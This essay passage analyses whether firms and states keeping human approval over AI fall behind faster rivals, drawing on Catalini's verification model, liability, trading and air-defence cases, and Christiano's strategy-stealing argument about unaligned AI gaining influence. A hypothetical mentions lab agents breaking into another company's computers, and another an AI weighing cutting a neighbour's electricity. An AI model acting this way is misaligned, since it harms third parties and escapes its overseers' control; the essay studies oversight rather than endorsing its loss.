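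A firm automates a task when AI is cheaper than a human worker. It can afford to verify the result if doing so costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for the check. This gives four possibilities, to which Catalini and colleagues give names:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
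| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

They define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can affordably verify. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can cheaply do 60, people can affordably check 50, and 40 are in both groups. The gap is 10 tasks, but 20 tasks are in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where AI can do the work cheaply and people can't affordably check it. If computing becomes cheaper and AI can cheaply do 90 of the tasks while people can still check only 50, at least 40 will be in that zone.

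The verification formula assigns a very high cost to checking work whose faults take a long time to appear. It makes a contract whose faults appear after two years cost twice as much to verify as one whose faults appear after one, even if both take twelve minutes to read. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying the expert is responsible for the outcome until it is known. That reasoning fits an insurer better than the wholesaler's manager, who reads each contract, signs it and moves on to the next.

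In the model, review capacity also shrinks, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI takes over the junior jobs in which they used to learn. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That suggests fewer people are in training, though it doesn't show that firms already lack reviewers. A firm can also cut its spending on training. A company that pays juniors for years while they become good reviewers may lose them to a rival that trained nobody.

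Unverified work can be profitable for a firm even when it does more harm than good, because the firm keeps everything it saves by not checking, while other people bear part of the harm. The loss may fall on a supplier, customer or bystander when a mistake comes to light, perhaps years later. Checking also produces tools and records of failures that other firms can use, so a firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Catalini and colleagues conclude that competing firms will check less than would be best for everyone.

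They model rival states in a similar way. Each state's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by ψ, which measures how much the rivalry matters. Suppose ψ is 1 and two states would each reach a capability of 10, or 6 if they paused to make their systems safer. If both pause, each state's security is 0, the same as if neither had paused. If only one pauses, its security is −4 and the other's is +4. The pause is equally long in both cases, but it harms a state only when that state pauses alone.

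None of this has been properly tested yet. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate their model from data. They treat the verification budget as given in the core model, and only sketch the part that explains why firms deploy too much unverified AI. Their examples include the flash crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to a large sell order and to one another, and buyers for American shares disappeared within minutes. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini uses the crash to warn of the hidden risk that builds up without verification. Such failures show that automated systems can go wrong faster than people can understand them, but not that firms that check their systems' work lose out to firms that don't.

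Experiments on individual workers don't settle that either. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey writes of a "verification tax" in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). The gain from AI is the time it saves in drafting minus the time someone spends checking the draft. Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer support staff about 14 per cent more productive, and a trial in which AI made experienced programmers about 19 per cent slower on their own projects. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which later models have far surpassed. Both studies measured how much AI helped people who stayed involved, and neither included a competitor that let AI work alone.

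### What a review is worth

For a single decision, an owner can compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Review pays if

error rate × detection rate × harm > cost of review

The detection rate here is the share of errors that review stops in time, so an error that someone notices but doesn't stop isn't counted. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool sometimes flagged a deviation, but no response ever undid it.

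Suppose one contract in a thousand contains a serious error that would do $10,000 of harm, and the manager stops half of these errors. Her review then saves an average of $5 per contract. If her time costs $3 per contract, review is worthwhile. If waiting for her also loses the firm $10 of business per contract, review costs $13 and the firm does better without it.

Better AI changes several of these numbers. If only one contract in ten thousand is bad, review is worth 50 cents, and the firm would drop it to save the manager's $3 even without a competitor. If the system moves on to contracts where an error does $1 million of harm, review is worth $500 at the original error rate, enough to justify the delay. So it makes sense to review large or risky decisions and let small ones go, even when both pass through the same system.

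The inequality leaves out some reasons an owner may want review. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $10, although the larger loss might bankrupt the firm. It doesn't count any value the owner places on making decisions personally. It also assumes the error rate is known, although the owner may learn that rate by reviewing some of the work.

#### Who pays for the errors

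The harm in the inequality matters to a firm only to the extent that the firm pays for it. If one in every thousand of the contracts has a $10,000 error, an unreviewed contract causes an average of $10 of harm. A reviewed contract causes $5 of harm and takes $3 of the manager's time, for a total of $8, ignoring delay. If firms pay for all the harm they cause, the firm that reviews its contracts has lower costs.

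If a rival operates where the law makes it pay for only a fifth of the harm, its unreviewed contracts cost it $2 each. It can then undercut the careful firm by $6, even though its contracts cost society more. In this example, paying $3 for review is worthwhile only if a firm bears at least 60 per cent of the harm.

Catalini and colleagues therefore favour strict liability, compulsory insurance and records that auditors can check. In their model, a firm that has to pay for harm spends more on verification as it deploys more agents, because more agents can do more damage. This works against the argument from competition. The firm spends less as its systems become better aligned, because there is less harm to prevent.

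Liability could make careful review a selling point. Catalini expects firms to move from selling software to guaranteeing results, and told Murray the companies that can understand and underwrite the risks "will be the ones that profit." A wholesaler that promises to compensate customers for its system's mistakes has good reason to prevent them, and customers who can't inspect its work can compare guarantees instead.

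Liability is weaker against very large harms, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $50 million causes $1 billion of damage, it bears at most a twentieth of the cost. Insurance can cover some of the rest, but Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that private insurers may be unable to cover the widest effects of highly capable AI.

#### When the rival's choice sets the cost of waiting

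Even full liability doesn't remove the problem of delay. Of the $10 that the wholesaler loses by waiting, only $1 may be real inconvenience to its customers, while the other $9 may be business that moves to a faster rival. If both firms reviewed their contracts, neither would lose that $9.

The table below shows the first firm's average cost per contract when each firm pays for all the harm it causes. Any business a slower firm loses goes to its rival.

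| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm reviews | $9 | $18 |
| First firm doesn't review | $1 | $10 |

When both firms review, each pays $9 per contract: $3 for the manager's time, $5 for the errors she misses and $1 for the customers' inconvenience. Each firm is better off without review whatever the other does, so both drop it and pay $10 instead. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A rule requiring both to review would save each firm $1 per contract.

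There is no dilemma if customers don't leave over a short delay. A rule requiring review also isn't necessarily a good one. If the real inconvenience were $4 instead of $1, two firms that reviewed would pay $12 each, and both would be better off if they dropped review together.

A court rule can prevent one side from gaining an advantage by skipping verification. Frey reports that a federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research, so every lawyer in that court has to spend the time. Unlike most business contracts, court filings are also read closely by an opponent with a strong interest in finding mistakes. In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with invented citations that its own review had missed, and opposing counsel found them.

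### Trading and air defence

High-frequency trading is one of the clearest cases in which a firm cannot keep human approval of each order and stay competitive. These firms try to act on a price before anyone else, often within a fraction of a millisecond, so a firm that waited even a second for approval would find the price gone. Rules don't require this approval, and customers don't ask for it.

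In August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, showed how expensive it can be when people step in too late. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through. In about 45 minutes, Knight made roughly four million trades and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Gwern finds this unsurprising because no firm in this business could stay profitable with many people in the loop, and the few it has need time to work out what has gone wrong.

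But a second person checking the installation, or an automatic limit on how much the program could buy, could have prevented most of the loss without anyone having to approve each order and without slowing ordinary trades. A rule that already applied to all brokers required such limits, and the Commission fined Knight for breaking it. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight bore almost the whole loss, so being liable for mistakes doesn't guarantee that a firm will prevent them.

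After the flash crash, regulators required exchanges to stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too far within a few minutes. These halts give people time to think without slowing individual trades, and because they apply to all traders at once, nobody gains by refusing to wait.

In air defence, the attacker determines how quickly the defender must decide. If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in 67 seconds. If thirty arrive together and one officer has to approve every shot, she has about two seconds for each. Navies and armies have therefore had weapons with automatic modes for decades. A commander decides when to switch the mode on, and the weapon then engages targets that meet set criteria.

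The same weapon may need different rules in different conditions. Under heavy attack, a few seconds of delay may lose the ship. In quieter conditions the delay does little harm, while a mistaken shot may destroy an airliner. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The US Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. Iraq fired few missiles in that war, while allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, so a rule designed for mass attack made less sense.

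An enemy's speed can make human approval impossible in some engagements but not in all. The risk is that forces train with the automatic mode, plan around it and leave it on even when they have time to decide for themselves.

### When too little supervision causes delay

Too little supervision can also slow a company down. Suppose an AI laboratory lets its agents work with hardly any oversight, and once a year they break into another company's computers. Each time, the laboratory stops training for two weeks, just under 4 per cent of the year, while its staff find out what happened and add safeguards. If closer supervision would prevent the break-ins but slow training by 3 per cent, the laboratory would get more training done over the year by supervising closely.

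If a break-in happened only every other year, the pauses would slow the first laboratory by just under 2 per cent on average, and it would be faster than the careful one. The inequality covers both cases if the harm includes the time a company spends finding out what went wrong. Supervising AI less therefore speeds a company up only if accidents are rare enough or delay somebody else instead.

### Why many firms still stop for people

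Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found little sign that firms using agents were getting rid of human approval. Firms would be doing so if approval were already a serious handicap in most businesses. The researchers surveyed people responsible for 86 agent systems that were in use or being piloted, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68 per cent said at most ten, and 47 per cent said fewer than five.

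Waiting does little harm to most of these firms. Two-thirds of the 53 respondents to a question about delay could accept response times of minutes or longer. Teams told Pan and colleagues that agents that took minutes were still ten times faster than people doing the same work. One such agent prepares insurance approval requests for clinicians. Fifteen of the 20 teams could let their agents run in the background, some overnight, while the other five needed immediate responses.

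These agents mostly compete with the old way of doing the work. If an agent finishes in ten minutes what used to take a person 100, a firm can add five minutes of review and still be much faster. Once its rivals have agents too, customers may compare its 15 minutes with the ten minutes of a rival that skips review, and the review could become a disadvantage. The survey can't show whether this is happening, because it didn't follow firms over time or compare their sales.

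Its figures are also a year old, and the sample came largely through the researchers' professional networks and events. Interventions can include more than approvals, since an agent that answers a question and waits for the next one has also stopped for a person. The interviews are better evidence of the teams' motives. Teams said they limited their agents' steps because problems were complex, plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. Several used agents that could only recommend actions for engineers to carry out. The teams' main concern was reliability, so review was part of what made the agents worth using.

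Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen firms' reasons to keep people in control. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They also count monitoring, limits on what a system can access and ways of shutting it down safely as forms of control, so people don't have to approve every action.

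They doubt that competition generally rewards recklessness, and point to self-driving cars. Waymo expanded slowly and became the leading American robotaxi company. Cruise expanded faster until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

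Cruise's failure was unusually visible, though, because a person was injured, the car was identifiable and a regulator could take the company off the road. Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite where buyers can't tell carefully checked work from unchecked work. Buyers then won't pay extra for checking, and firms that do it lose business to cheaper ones. Economists call this a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows about.

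So the disagreement depends largely on how soon harm becomes visible and whether anyone can trace it to the firm responsible. A bad contract may cost a customer money for years before she notices, and she may never learn that nobody read it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also assumes that AI makes costly mistakes. If systems become so reliable that review rarely prevents a mistake, the commercial reason for review weakens, and owners who still want to approve decisions will have to justify the delay some other way.

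## Does a slower owner end up with less influence?

A firm that keeps human approval may grow every year and still lose influence, because influence depends on what others have. If two firms bid for the same warehouse, the richer one gets it, even if both are ten times richer than they were last year. Military strength is also relative to that of other armies. So premise 5, that an owner who falls behind faster rivals loses influence, doesn't require her to become poorer. The main argument against the premise is that an owner with obedient AI has no reason to fall behind, since she can do whatever her rivals do.

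### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. He divides the people into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI and as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each of the hundred parties should expect to end up with a hundredth of the influence, so people together should expect to keep 99 per cent.

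A slower owner can keep their influence only under the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that people with aligned AI can match whatever unaligned AI does. If an unaligned AI can get rich by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the profits into its owner's account. The influence an aligned AI gains for its owner has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

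The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which analyses games where every player has the same options and the players divide a fixed total. Her results protect only majorities. Suppose each player picks one of a hundred doors, and those who chose the most popular door share a prize. If just over half the players privately agree on a door, each of the others has a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking it. Together, the others can expect at most 1 per cent of the prize, even if they are 49 per cent of the players. So equal rules and equal skill don't guarantee careful owners a fair share if they are in the minority.

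Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail, but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on. He thinks the most important failure is that people may be unable to align AI at all, a problem that doesn't arise if AI is obedient. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, suggested in reply that the assumption makes more sense as a goal people should work toward. An owner who adopts that goal has to ask whether she can reach it while still approving what her system does.

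### What a careful owner can't copy

An owner with an approval rule can find the same deals as her rival, offer the same prices and reinvest in the same industries, but she can't reinvest as soon as a deal closes. Although the two owners have equal money and equally good AI, their positions are no longer symmetric, because her rival can make moves that she has ruled out.

The last failure on Christiano's list is the closest to this case. People care about things besides their influence over the distant future. If unaligned AI started with 1 per cent of resources and used all of it to gain influence, while people used only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10 per cent of the influence. He regards this as a one-time advantage, which the majority might win back, for instance by taxing savers.

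Preferences about how to acquire resources are more troublesome, because a competitor without such scruples could pull ahead. Christiano thinks that strong preferences of this kind probably break the assumption, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous. He expects the overall effect to be small because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves, but he isn't confident. Insisting on approval is a preference of this kind, though he doesn't use it as an example. Its effect can be small or enormous, depending on how often the owner has to wait.

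### How a small delay compounds

Suppose two equally rich owners invest in projects that take a year and earn 5 per cent, and reinvest everything after each one. Human approval takes 5 per cent of the year, or about 18 days. AI then makes the rest of the work ten times faster. One owner lets AI do the approving as well and completes ten cycles a year. The other keeps human approval, takes 1.45 times as long per cycle by the delay formula from Amdahl's law, and completes 6.9.

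After ten years the rival has completed 100 cycles and has about 131 times as much money as at the start. The first owner has completed 69 cycles and has 29 times her starting money, but her share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50 to 18 per cent. If AI makes the work a hundred times faster, the rival completes 100 cycles in one year and she completes 17. Her share of their combined wealth is then less than 2 per cent by the end of that year.

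In general, if each cycle earns a return r and the rival completes d more cycles a year than she does, her share after t years is

1 / (1 + (1 + r)^(d × t))

d is about 3.1 at a tenfold speed-up and 83 at a hundredfold one. As long as d stays above zero, her share keeps falling towards zero, and the speed-up determines whether this takes decades or months.

The human share of the original task matters just as much. Eighteen days is realistic for a board that has to meet, but an always-available manager could approve a project in twelve minutes. If approval took twelve minutes of the original year, the owner would still hold about 47 per cent of the joint wealth after ten years at a hundredfold speed-up. With the same AI and the same returns, an owner who requires approval can therefore lose almost all of their share of the wealth or almost none of it, depending on how long approval takes.

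### What else could set the pace

The example assumes that a cycle earns 5 per cent however short it is. At a hundred cycles a year, that means multiplying one's money by 131 every year, and an owner who kept this up would eventually run out of investments to buy. Many investments also earn money because time passes. Making decisions about a vineyard or a rented house ten times as often doesn't make it yield ten times as much in a year. If an investment earns 5 per cent a year whatever anyone does, splitting the year into ten cycles gives about half a per cent for each. The rival then gains nothing from speed, and the first owner loses only what her money could have earned while it lay idle.

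Energy, materials or customers may also hold both owners back. Suppose a fifth of the original year goes on shipping, which AI can't speed up. The first owner's share of the joint wealth after ten years then depends on the speed-up as follows:

| Speed-up | AI can speed up everything except human approval | A fifth of the year also goes on shipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% |
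| 10 | 18% | 44% |
| 100 | practically nothing | 39% |

With shipping, the rival can never complete more than five cycles a year, and the first owner approaches four, so her share after ten years can't fall below 38 per cent. But the effect of the rival's extra cycle compounds, and after 50 years at those rates the first owner would hold only 8 per cent. Steps that stay slow for everyone make the loss much more gradual but don't prevent it, as long as both owners keep reinvesting at the same return.

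The loss is also smaller if gains don't compound. Suppose a limited number of good building plots come up for sale, and each owner takes the next one as soon as their last purchase is complete. The owners then divide the plots in proportion to their speed. The slower owner gets 41 per cent of them at a tenfold speed-up and 14 per cent at a hundredfold speed-up, but having fewer plots doesn't make her slower in the next round. Premise 5 is therefore strongest where gains help produce further gains, as profits, data or conquered territory might, and where little else limits the pace.

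### Competing now and deciding later

If influence is flexible, people don't have to decide how to use it while they are gaining it. Christiano builds on this point in proposing to decouple deliberation from competition. AI systems would make money, fight if necessary and protect their owners, all at full speed, while the owners think and talk at their own pace about what they want. Once the owners have decided, they would direct the resources to it. Rivals could also agree to stop competing until they had finished deliberating, but Christiano considers that a lot to ask, because they would have to halt military conflict and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later.

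Decoupling replaces a delay in every cycle with a single delay. Suppose the first owner spends one month at the start deciding what her system is for, then lets it run without approvals. At a tenfold speed-up, she misses less than one cycle and ends up with 49 per cent of the joint wealth. At a hundredfold speed-up, she misses about eight cycles and ends up with 40 per cent. Her share stays constant after the first month because both owners then grow at the same rate.

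A single delay does more harm if the first to finish takes everything, as in a race for a patent. Suppose two owners are racing and luck gives one of them a lead of up to three months, with either owner equally likely to get it and every length equally likely. If neither pauses, each wins half the time. If one pauses for a month, she wins a third of the time. That is a serious loss, but she can know its size beforehand, and it doesn't grow with each decision her system makes.

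On this view, an owner who approves every action will fall behind, but she can stay in charge without doing so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI could increase their effective control. If so, refusing could be a grave mistake. But if a system left alone for ten years reports that it has gathered a fortune for its owner, she still needs a way to confirm that the fortune exists and that the system will spend it as she asks.

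She also has to survive the ten years with her judgement intact. If her system aims to do whatever she wants, her enemies have two ways to attack that they wouldn't have if its aim were fixed. Christiano points out that they can threaten her life, for example with an engineered disease, or manipulate her to change what she wants. She could avoid manipulation by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions, but most people would hate to live like that, and talking to others is a large part of how they work out what they want.

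### Decisions that can't wait

Christiano raises another problem with his own proposal. Suppose two owners have equal wealth and equally good AI, and luck will leave one of them with 90 per cent of everything. Before they know which, both might agree that the loser will get a third of the total. Each would give up some of what she might win in return for protection against losing nearly everything. Once one of them has the 90 per cent, she has no selfish reason to make that agreement.

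If the owners need five years to reach such an agreement and their AI systems settle the contest in one, the owners lose the opportunity. They could hurry, but then competition would determine how fast they deliberate, which decoupling was meant to prevent. They might instead quickly make a minimal agreement, such as a promise to divide everything later in the way they would have agreed to before they knew the winner. They would then need a prediction of their own negotiations that both owners trusted, and a way to hold the winner to her promise. Christiano calls such ideas weird and says he has no real answer.

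Other decisions can't wait because the AI system needs an answer before it can continue. Suppose a government's system discovers that it could win a trade dispute by cutting off a neighbouring country's electricity for an hour. The ministers have never considered doing this, so they have no preference for the system to follow. It can decide against the move and perhaps lose the dispute, guess what the ministers would say, or ask them and wait. Questions like this keep coming up in competition, because each side gains by finding moves that the other hasn't foreseen. A government could rule out whole classes of move in advance, but only those it has thought of.

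So decoupling works best when gaining influence raises few new questions about what the owner wants. A fund that trades shares can put off most of those questions until it has made its profits. A state in a military crisis has to answer many of them during the crisis, such as whether it is willing to bomb a city.

### Wei Dai's objections

In comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that an AI system can't be both fully competitive and fully responsive to its owner. A corrigible system, meaning one that lets its owner correct it, respects her current preferences, even those based on mistakes. A rival's system can exploit those mistakes. For example, she may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. If she approves only what she understands, she would turn that strategy down, so requiring her approval can make her system's decisions worse as well as slower.

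Christiano replied that the owner's preferences needn't be so detailed. She could tell her system to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits, without choosing the type of company. Wei Dai answered that Christiano's earlier work described much narrower aims, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences when arguing that such a system is safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete.

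Christiano explained that he meant what people would prefer on reflection, even if they can't see it now. An owner may not know which resources will be useful to her in twenty years and still want her system to gather them. Under this definition, the system doesn't have to wait for her, because it acts on its estimate of what she would endorse. But her approval is then only hypothetical. If she doubts the estimate, she has to check it, which leaves her with the same problem as an owner who relies on an AI reviewer.

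Wei Dai also doubts that people would deliberate well if their AI systems shielded them from competition. A firm whose directors believe something absurd usually goes bankrupt, and its rivals learn from the failure. If obedient AI kept the firm rich regardless, the directors could keep their belief indefinitely. Wei Dai suggests that good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies that had them did better than others. Without that pressure, these habits might drift as clothing fashions do.

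Christiano shares some of this worry, but he sees little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad ideas. Wei Dai thinks that poor deliberation could destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that the loss would be about 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones. Neither has data to support these numbers. If Wei Dai is right, an owner who keeps her influence by letting AI compete for her may still use it poorly.

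### Labour, values and what people care about

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished human labour from human values. When parents hire a security guard, the guard supplies the labour and the parents supply the values that direct it, in this case concern for their children, so the parents don't need to be good at fighting burglars themselves. Carlsmith expects human workers to be uncompetitive at nearly everything in the long run, but he points out that human values might still compete if AI did the work.

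Approval is labour in this sense. If parents told the guard to wake them and get their consent before stopping a burglar, their children's safety would depend on how quickly the parents woke up. Similarly, if an owner requires human approval, the success of her values depends on work that people do slowly. A rival with worse values and no such requirement can beat her, even though her aims aren't hard for an AI system to pursue.

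An owner who values making some decisions herself can accept the loss from being slower on the few that matter most to her. She can also postpone many of these decisions until the AI system has done its work, when she decides what to do with the proceeds and no rival is waiting to overtake her.

Some values put their holder at a disadvantage even when AI carries them out perfectly. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who refuses to lie, cheat or steal while competing with someone who doesn't. He also suggests that people who reflect less may have an advantage, even if they would regret their choices on reflection. So Carlsmith's distinction doesn't fully remove the disadvantage of deliberating, because an owner who stops requiring approval for the work can still lose to a rival who never asks whether a profitable strategy is wrong.

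### Agreements with rivals who don't want to slow down

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from contests that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have reason to agree to limits if they can trust each other to keep them. The two wholesalers who each gained a dollar per contract from a rule requiring review were in a similar position. A rival who sees no value in human approval and loses no money by skipping it has nothing to gain from such a rule.

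The extreme case in Carlsmith's talk is a "locust-like" competitor, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Nobody can persuade it to slow down by pointing out the waste on both sides, because it doesn't regard this as waste. Other owners would have to prevent anyone from creating such a competitor, or stop it from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of such restraint, but he warns that whoever had the power to impose it could use that power to oppress people or stop useful change.

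Few actual firms or states want only to expand as fast as possible. A rival company that drops human approval usually does so to make money, so other owners could pay it to keep approval or fine it for dropping it. The payment or fine has to match what the rival gains by going faster. If that gain rises as AI speeds up, the payment or fine has to rise too, or the agreement may fail.

### What a faster rival can take

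How much the slower owner loses depends on whether others can take what she already has. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that conflict in space would favour defenders. In that case, someone who reaches distant resources first can protect them easily, and the commenter estimates that letting locust-like competitors do as they please would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is less sure, and says he is struck by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender.

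When defending is easier than attacking, speed is less useful for taking things from other people and more useful for claiming things that nobody owns. If the first to arrive can easily hold a place, a slower owner keeps what she has, but others claim the rest. On Earth, most land already has an owner, and courts and police protect that ownership, so a slow landowner may be fairly secure. But courts and police don't protect a slow wholesaler from losing customers, who can leave whenever they like.

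A military advantage for defenders may also protect a slower owner only temporarily. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, and military strength is proportional to wealth. In the compounding example with nothing else to hold the owners back, the rival has three times the first owner's wealth after about seven years at a tenfold speed-up, and after about three months at a hundredfold one. The first owner stays safe permanently only if the gap stops growing or defence becomes cheaper just as fast. She could also let her AI system run her defences without approval, while people still decide whether to start a war.

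Political influence doesn't always follow wealth. In most elections, a citizen who takes a month to choose a candidate has one vote, the same as a neighbour whose AI system chooses in a second. Elections also take place on fixed dates, so a party that prepares a thousand campaigns in a week doesn't get more chances to win. The faster party can still test more messages, answer its opponents sooner and reach voters first. But voters have only so much time to read what either party sends, which limits the value of sending more.

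Voters can also use the law against faster competitors. Christiano notes that a large majority doesn't need to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can forbid that strategy. The majority could lose that power if the faster minority gradually used its wealth to gain political or military control. If, in his division of 99 per cent to 1, the majority keeps human approval, the minority doesn't, and both invest on the terms of the compounding example, the majority holds less than half of all wealth after about 30 years at a tenfold speed-up, or about 14 months at a hundredfold one. Legislators who waited to see whether dropping approval was an advantage would have decades to respond in the first case, but in the second, a parliament that took two years to pass a law would act too late.
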